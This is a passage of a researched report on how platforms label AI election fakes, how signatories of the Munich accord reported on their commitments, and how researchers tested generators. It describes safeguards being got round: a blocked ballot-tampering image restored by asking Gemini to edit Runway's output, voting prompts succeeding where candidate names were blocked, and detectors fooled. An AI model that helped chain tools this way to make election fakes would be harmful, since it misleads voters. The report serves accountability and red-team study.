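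The posts stay up, however, and the penalty doesn't affect accounts that were never in the program, such as those posting propaganda for political reasons. It also covers only AI content. 404 Media reports that old war footage and clips from the video game *Arma 3* had circulated as news in one conflict after another. Both can violate X's general policy, but neither triggers the new penalty. The rule does address a real incentive, since the Facebook page behind the fake Haifa video had also been eligible to earn money from its viewers.

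X has also been returning to labels. In November 2025 users noticed a "manipulated media" tag under some posts and a warning in the share menu, according to MEXC's *X introduces new 'manipulated media' label to flag doctored images and videos* (2025). A year later Michael O'Herlihy, X's head of brand safety, presented automatic labels that would also explain how AI had been used in a post. Creators could dispute the labels, and X hopes to train its detector on their feedback, according to Hutchinson's *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels* (2026). X was still developing the labels in November 2026.

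### The three platforms compared

Meta tightened its disclosure rule on December 2, 2026. It had previously required an AI label on realistic video and audio but not on images. *Instagram to stop recommending realistic AI-generated posts without labels* (Sunnetci, 2026) reports that Instagram now requires one on photorealistic images too. When Meta detects an undisclosed post on Facebook or Instagram, it stops recommending the post until the creator adds a label or wins a review. *Facebook expands AI disclosures* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Facebook restricts the whole profile or page of creators who repeatedly fail to disclose.

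The Oversight Board wanted Meta to demote posts with High Risk labels. Meta's December rule instead demotes posts that hide their use of AI, so the creator of a deceptive fake can keep its reach by disclosing that AI was used. The rule also depends on detection, and Instagram acknowledges that its systems cannot identify every AI-generated post.

| | Meta | YouTube | X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Realistic AI content; for High Risk labels, a high risk of deceiving the public on an important matter | Realistic AI content in the listed cases, and AI music | Misleading media that may cause widespread confusion or serious harm |
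| Edits made without AI | Covered by the High Risk label only | Outside the disclosure rule | Covered, as is genuine footage with a false context |
| Who labels | Uploaders, automated systems and, for High Risk labels, policy staff | Uploaders, automated systems and reviewers | X's automated systems; users add Community Notes |
| Consequence | A label; no recommendations for undisclosed AI content that Meta detects | A label; possible removal or loss of revenue for persistent nondisclosure | Reduced reach, deletion or suspension; loss of revenue for undisclosed AI war videos |

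X has the broadest rule, but its staff must judge deception and harm in each case, and it reserves the right not to act when the evidence is unclear. YouTube's requirement is easier to apply because uploaders only have to know how the video was made, but as a result YouTube treats a harmless travel clip with AI-generated scenery much the same as a fabricated confession by a politician.

### How often the labels appear

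For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters made a clip with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, checked that it carried Content Credentials, and posted it to eight platforms with the default settings. Only YouTube disclosed that the clip was not real. Its label, "Altered or synthetic content", did not mention AI and appeared in a description that viewers had to open. All eight platforms removed the Content Credentials from the file, so viewers could not check its origin themselves.

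One clip is not enough to estimate a failure rate, but Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, reported a much larger test the same month in *Tech platforms promised to label AI content. They're not delivering* (2025). Over three weeks, its journalists published 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labeled 169, or about 33%. Pinterest did best, at 55%. TikTok labeled videos from its own AI tool but no others, and Google and Meta regularly failed to label material from their own generators. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute the findings.

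Indicator repeated the exercise in March 2026, making more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posting them on the same five platforms (Mantzarlis, 2026, *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*). LinkedIn and Pinterest each labeled 67%, YouTube roughly half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labeled 15 of 105 images (14%) and was the only platform that had not improved since October.

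The tools used to generate content are partly responsible for missing labels. *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* (2026), from IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, found that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labeled every item made with OpenAI's models. The items YouTube missed must therefore have been made with tools from Meta or from YouTube's parent, Google. Mantzarlis found that Meta did not seem to add Content Credentials to images and videos from its meta.ai site, which leaves other platforms without that signal. The device used for uploading also affected labeling.

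Andy Parsons, who leads Adobe's work on content authenticity, told Indicator that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally. Together with the perfect score for OpenAI's material, this suggests that much of the problem is a matter of priorities, because a platform that reliably reads one company's marks has already done a good part of the technical work.

These tests were also comparatively easy, since the second audit used only generators from large companies that have promised to mark their output. Neither audit included X, so the Post's single clip is the only one of these tests that covers it. The published results also cover missed labels but not genuine footage wrongly labeled as AI, an error that could do more damage in wartime.

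All three tests predate YouTube's automatic labels of May 2026, and there seems to have been no comparable audit since. YouTube's labeling rate may now be higher than the roughly 50% measured in March. In August 2026 Indicator tested AI companies' own detection tools. It found detectors for only six of thirteen companies and fooled all but one of them.

### What labels do to viewers

According to The Washington Post, Arosha Bandara of the Open University and Dilrukshi Gamage of the University of Colombo found that labeling content as AI-generated effectively informed people that it was fake. That matters most for a clip like the Haifa video, whose effect depends on viewers taking it for real footage. It matters less for the Harris parody, since someone can know that the voice is cloned and still agree with the message or share it.

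Labels can also change how people respond to content that isn't deceptive. Billo's *Platform AI labeling in 2026* (2026), a marketing company's guide for advertisers, reports experiments at Copenhagen Business School that put different labels on the same emotional posts. Emotional engagement was about 46 points lower when the label named AI as the source than when it named a person. Engagement is different from belief, and the result doesn't show that people would share a political fake less often. But it suggests that honest creators may lose engagement by disclosing their use of AI, even where the platform imposes no penalty, which gives them a reason not to disclose it.

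Few people look beyond the label. Meta's *Labeling AI Content* reports that users saw "AI info" labels on more than 360 million pieces of content on Facebook alone during 29 days in October 2024. They interacted with the label on nearly 6 million pieces across all of Meta's apps, which is less than 2% of the Facebook total alone. Most viewers therefore learn only what a word or two on the screen can tell them, so YouTube's decision to move its labels out of the description may matter as much as its new detector. But while so many labels are missing, viewers who come to rely on better-placed ones may mistake an unlabeled fake for genuine footage.

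## Did the signatories keep their promises?

The Munich accord set no schedule for reports, so outsiders know about compliance mostly from what the companies chose to disclose. The companies had three occasions to report: a US senator's letter in May 2024, an update on the accord's website in September, and a request from the Brennan Center in December. The Center graded all the answers in February 2025. Researchers have also tested the companies' generators directly, and the results were less favorable.

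### Three occasions to report

Mark Warner, then chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told reporters in May 2024 that it was time for the companies to "show us the beef", according to CyberScoop's *AI companies promise to protect our elections*. On May 14 he wrote to 26 of the 27 signatories. His office's *Senate Intel Chairman Pushes Companies to Follow Through On Commitments* (2024) lists his nine questions. They covered Content Credentials and labels, public education, help for journalists and election officials, detection tools, complaint channels for victims of impersonation, and information-sharing between platforms. He also asked whether each company would join a common database of media that broke platform rules.

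The companies had ten days to answer Warner's office. Twenty-two signatories eventually replied, counting LinkedIn and GitHub, for which Microsoft answered. Gen, Inflection AI, NetApp and Nota did not reply, and Warner's office never contacted ZEFR.

Senator Mark Warner gave a mixed verdict in his office's *Chairman Warner Shares Responses from AI Companies on Efforts to Crack Down*, published on August 7, 2024. Many companies had clear policies against misuse and tested their models before release, but he saw "a very concerning lack of specificity and resourcing" in enforcement. Few gave victims of impersonation a clear way to report it. With less than 100 days to the presidential election, he was also deeply concerned that the industry had no robust, standard way to share information about harmful fakes. Even that gap did not clearly breach the accord, because the companies had promised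 only to explore ways of sharing.

For the September update, signatories wrote short entries on topics they chose. The Brennan Center's scoring sheets include entries from 14 of the 27 signatories, although the center wrote in its study that fewer than half took part. Microsoft reported 150 training sessions for 4,700 participants from political organizations. LG AI Research cited an ethics course planned for 2026, after the accord's expiry.

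On December 18, 2024, the Brennan Center asked the signatories for a written statement, preferably addressing each numbered commitment, and gave them about a month. Twelve of the 27 responded. Only ElevenLabs, Google, LG AI Research, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok reported on all three occasions.

### How the Brennan Center graded the answers

The Center rated each company on each of the eight commitments, once per occasion. The Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) explains the ratings:

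- **Met:** the company described specific actions covering most of the examples in the accord.
- **Partially met:** it described some relevant work, but too vaguely or too narrowly.
- **Not met:** it submitted no report, or its report left the commitment out.
- **Not applicable:** the commitment did not fit its products. The Center did not expect Arm, a chip designer, to have a policy on election fakes.

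The reviewers were stricter where the accord used firm wording than where it said "might include", but they assumed good faith and did not check any claim against outside evidence. "Met" therefore means that a company described enough activity, not that the activity took place or had any effect.

A "not met" rating is just as easy to misread. It means that a company reported nothing about a commitment, not that the company was found to have broken its promise. Companies that submitted nothing account for 65.5% of these ratings, and companies that submitted a report but skipped the commitment account for the other 34.5%.

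The reports were also incomplete. According to the Brennan Center, about 85% of the companies gave Warner some information, and their replies addressed 75% of the eight commitments on average. Across all three reporting occasions, the companies that reported addressed an average of only 66.4%.

Some of the gaps may be due to the questions the companies were asked. The accord's second commitment was to assess models for election risks, but none of Warner's nine questions asked about this. Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI did not mention such assessments in their replies to him, and the Center rated all three "not met" for those replies. When the Center wrote in December, OpenAI described its testing by outside experts. The Center then raised its rating to "met", but this shows only that OpenAI had now reported the work.

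The grading was also uneven, so a one-grade difference between companies means little. Meta's September update mentioned extensive red-teaming, meaning deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave, but the Center rated the commitment "partially met" because Meta gave no examples involving election fakes. Schrantz (2025), replying for Amazon, described red-teaming for chemical, biological and nuclear risks and did not mention elections, yet the Center rated the same commitment "met".

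### Meta's score, step by step

For each commitment, the Center used the best of the three ratings as the composite. Meta, for example, answered Warner and contributed to the September update but did not reply to the Center, so it received eight "not met" ratings for December.

| Commitment | Reply to Warner | September update | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology against the risks | Met | Met | Met |
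| Assessing models | Not met | Partially met | Partially met |
| Detecting fakes | Met | Met | Met |
| Addressing fakes | Met | Met | Met |
| Industry cooperation | Partially met | Met | Met |
| Transparency | Met | Met | Met |
| Work with outside experts | Partially met | Partially met | Partially met |
| Public education | Met | Not met | Met |

Based on either report alone, Meta would have met five commitments, partially met two and failed to meet one. In the composite, it met six and partially met two. Public education counts as met because Meta had told Warner about its media-literacy campaigns with European fact-checkers, although the September update mentioned no education work. Meta's silence in December did not count against it either.

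Keeping the best rating is reasonable if the aim is to learn whether a company ever reported work on a commitment. A campaign that ran in the spring should still count, even if the autumn report omits it. But this method hides any decline during the year, and a company can get a good rating from one thorough letter.

Meta received a rating of "met" for addressing fakes, partly because it described its High Risk label and its fact-checking network. In October 2024, while the accord was in force, it declined to label the alleged vote-rigging audio from Iraqi Kurdistan. One case cannot establish how Meta handled fakes in general, but a study based on Meta's own description could not take it into account. Days after the accord expired, Meta announced that it would end its American fact-checking program.

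### Microsoft, X and NetApp

Microsoft's composite was nearly as good as Meta's, with six commitments met, one partially met and one not met. It missed the commitment on assessing models because it never reported any assessment of how people could misuse its models for election fakes, even when the Center asked about each commitment in turn. Microsoft may well have done such work, since red-teaming was common in the industry, but the public had no way to know.

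X reported only to Warner, and the Center rated one commitment met, four partially met and three not met. On detection, X wrote that its safety teams "remain alert to any attempt to manipulate the platform". It named no detection technology and did not say whether it read other companies' markers. The Center rated the commitment to address fakes as met because X had written policies against misleading media. X left up Elon Musk's repost of the cloned Kamala Harris voice that July under the same policies.

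NetApp, a data-storage company, never submitted anything and got "not met" on all eight commitments. That score overstates the importance of its case, because several commitments applied to NetApp as poorly as the four from which the Center excused Gen, a security company. NetApp's failure to report reveals more about the accord, because it shows that a company could take credit for signing and never explain what it had done.

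Even detailed reports could omit how many fakes a platform had missed. TikTok told the Center that, of the videos it removed under its integrity and authenticity rules in the third quarter of 2024, it had found over 97% before anyone reported them. This percentage counts only removed videos, so it could be just as high if TikTok had missed most of the fakes on its platform. To estimate how many it missed, someone would have to check a random sample of the videos that stayed up.

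### Would the signatories' tools make election fakes?

Outsiders can test an image generator without the company's help by asking it for fakes. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, did so within weeks of the signing. For *Fake Image Factories* (2024), its researchers gave 40 prompts each to tools from three signatories (OpenAI, Microsoft and Stability AI) and to Midjourney, which had not signed. The tools produced election disinformation in 41% of the 160 tests. Midjourney had the highest rate, at 65%.

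OpenAI's and Microsoft's tools refused every request for a picture of a candidate, but across all four tools, prompts about voting itself, such as ballots in the trash, succeeded 59% of the time. Requests for pictures of candidates are simple to block with a list of famous names. Requests for pictures of ballot boxes are harder to block because they don't need to name anyone, and a journalist illustrating an article could enter a similar prompt.

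The group found the same weakness in voice cloning. In *Attack of the Voice Clones* (2024), it tested six tools and got a convincing fake of a politician in about 80% of 240 attempts. ElevenLabs, the only signatory among the six, blocked cloning of the American and British politicians but allowed it for prominent politicians from the European Union. ElevenLabs had told Warner that its "no-go voices" safeguard prevented the cloning of people such as active candidates. The safeguard existed but was incomplete in a year when the EU elected its parliament.

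In August 2024 xAI, Musk's AI company, gave its chatbot Grok an image generator that readily made realistic pictures of the presidential candidates, and offered it to paying users of X. X had signed the accord but xAI had not, so the promises about generators did not cover a tool available on a signatory's own platform. Tech Brew (2024) reported that Musk also posted an AI-generated picture of Harris in a red communist-style uniform, but did not name the tool used to make it.

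Later tests suggest little lasting progress. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, describes tests that the Brennan Center ran between February and August 2026. Every generator produced convincing false content, including a person stuffing a stack of mail ballots into a drop box, a federal memo about millions of ineligible voters, and a raid on a voter registration drive. Most chatbots then failed to recognize the fakes as AI-generated, even their own. The chatbots did much better with text, and all six declined to endorse false claims about elections.

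Some refusals were easy to undo. Runway, a video and image generator, made a scene of someone tampering with mail but replaced the ballots with ordinary letters. The researchers then asked Google's Gemini to put the ballots back in the picture, and it did. One company's safeguards do little good if people can get around them with another company's tool, which is a good argument for a joint agreement that covers generators.

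*Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) reports that only one of six companies showed real safety improvements when the Center repeated its image tests in October 2026. OpenAI's ChatGPT now answered prompts about election fraud with cartoons. Gemini had stopped putting a visible watermark on its pictures. Meta AI produced a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April, though some of the text was garbled.

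OpenAI's improvement may be narrow. Days later, NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) reported that the company's new image generator produced pictures of false claims about midterm candidates in 80% of cases. Both results can be right, because the Center asked for scenes of election fraud and NewsGuard asked for pictures about candidates.

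When the Center's researchers asked Grok about its rules, it responded that "Election disinformation isn't listed in disallowed activities." A chatbot can be wrong about its maker's policies, so the fakes are better evidence.

None of this proves a breach. The 2026 tests came after the commitments had expired, and even in 2024 the companies had not promised that their tools would refuse such requests. But the tests show that a "met" rating is weak evidence of how a product behaves. The Center gave OpenAI full marks on all eight commitments, although one of OpenAI's tools had produced fakes in March 2024.

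### Did the accord make a difference?

AI fakes played a smaller part in the 2024 elections than many people had feared. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined every case in a database kept by *Wired* magazine. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. Some campaigns, for example, had used AI to improve their own material, and journalists in Venezuela had used AI presenters to avoid arrest. For the deceptive cases, Kapoor and Narayanan judged that people could have made similar content cheaply without AI. They also cited a count by the News Literacy Project, an education group, in which cheapfakes (fakes made without AI) about the US election outnumbered AI fakes seven to one.

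Meta's figures support the same conclusion. In December 2024, Meta said AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of all the misinformation its fact-checkers had rated around that year's major elections. That total included misinformation on other subjects, so AI's share of political misinformation alone may have been higher. The fact-checkers could also review only a fraction of posts and could not see private messages, where a voice clone might do the most harm. Even so, the figure does not suggest that AI election fakes were widespread.

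The rarity of AI fakes in the 2024 elections is not good evidence that the accord worked. If deceivers could get what they wanted from ordinary editing, which the accord did not cover, AI fakes would have been rare even without a pledge. The FCC also banned AI-generated voices in robocalls soon after the fake Biden calls, and sixteen US states passed laws on AI in elections, according to *‘Not the AI election’* (Tuquero, 2024). Above all, tests by the Center for Countering Digital Hate suggest that the signatories' tools were not much of an obstacle, and that anyone who wanted an AI picture of discarded ballots in 2024 could probably have made one with them.

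The accord may still have changed some companies' behavior. The clearest example is Stability AI, which told Warner that after signing, it began intercepting prompts for political disinformation in its Stable Assistant before the system produced anything, according to the Brennan Center's notes on its reply. Those checks could not stop people who had downloaded its models from producing such content. Meta joined the steering committee of C2PA in September 2024, and OpenAI joined that year too, but the coalition was older than the accord and they might have joined anyway.

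Meta said that in the month before the US election its image generator rejected 590,000 requests for pictures of Donald Trump, Kamala Harris, Joe Biden and the two vice-presidential candidates. Many of those requests were probably harmless, and people who were refused could try another tool. Meta would also have had good reasons to block such pictures without an accord, so the number is better evidence that safeguards were useful than that the pledge was.

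The Brennan Center conceded that there was no direct evidence that AI disinformation had changed the outcome of a major election, but argued that looking only at immediately measurable effects misses a deeper threat, because fakes erode people's ability to trust any information. Just Security's *The Munich Security Conference Provides an Opportunity to Improve on the AI* gives some support for this. It reports that people were unsure whether recordings of politicians were authentic, and that Romania's Constitutional Court cited extensive use of AI when it annulled the country's presidential election over evidence of Russian interference.

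The reply is plausible, but it does not show that the accord worked. A slow loss of trust would be hard to separate from the effects of partisan media, ordinary lies and cheapfakes, and the Center gave examples of it but did not measure it. If the damage is real but invisible, the companies' reports would not have shown whether the companies reduced it. This is the strongest reason for independent audits, which could at least measure how many fakes a platform misses and how often a generator makes them.

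### After the accord expired

The commitments expired at the end of 2024, and no new agreement replaced them. Two weeks later TrueMedia, a signatory that had offered free deepfake detection to journalists and fact-checkers, shut down. It had said it would release its technology as open source.

Most proposals for a new agreement focused on verification. The Brennan Center wanted detailed reporting standards and a fund, paid for by the signatories, to finance audits overseen by a board of experts from universities and civil society. A shared fund would prevent any single company from threatening to take its business elsewhere after a bad result, as it could if it bought its own audits.

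Just Security asked for permanent, well-funded safety teams, better access to data for researchers, and disclosures modeled on the Santa Clara Principles, a set of transparency standards for social media. Companies that follow those standards disclose enforcement numbers and the error rates of their automated decisions. TikTok's answer did not include figures of this kind.

In 2024, Warner had asked the companies about the state of information-sharing and about a common database. In his March 2026 letters about the midterms, he urged platforms to "initiate" information-sharing and to keep a public database of rule-breaking media, with privacy safeguards for victims. The wording suggests that he had got little of what he wanted in the intervening two years. He acknowledged that the malicious uses of 2024 had largely failed to affect the elections, but warned that the tools had improved greatly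 while federal support had shrunk. He invited the companies to commit publicly to the measures he listed.

On June 17, 2026, 24 civil rights, voting and labor groups asked the companies to "commit, or re-commit" to the accord's measures for future elections. Their open letter, Verified Voting's *A Call to Tech Companies* (2026), went further than the accord. The groups wanted transparency reports before and after the November vote, with enforcement figures broken down by rule, language and how each problem was found. They also wanted stricter measures from 90 days before the election until officials certified the results, and a return to professional fact-checking in the United States.

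No company seems to have publicly recommitted to the accord before the vote on November 3, but several made their own plans. *How OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) examined three of these plans in June. Two weeks before the vote, Democratic lawmakers were still warning technology companies about "backsliding" on election security, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Democrats warn tech firms of election security ‘backsliding’ ahead of midterms*. By election day, the leading AI companies had opened election "war rooms", according to *The frontier labs launch election war rooms* (Newton, 2026).
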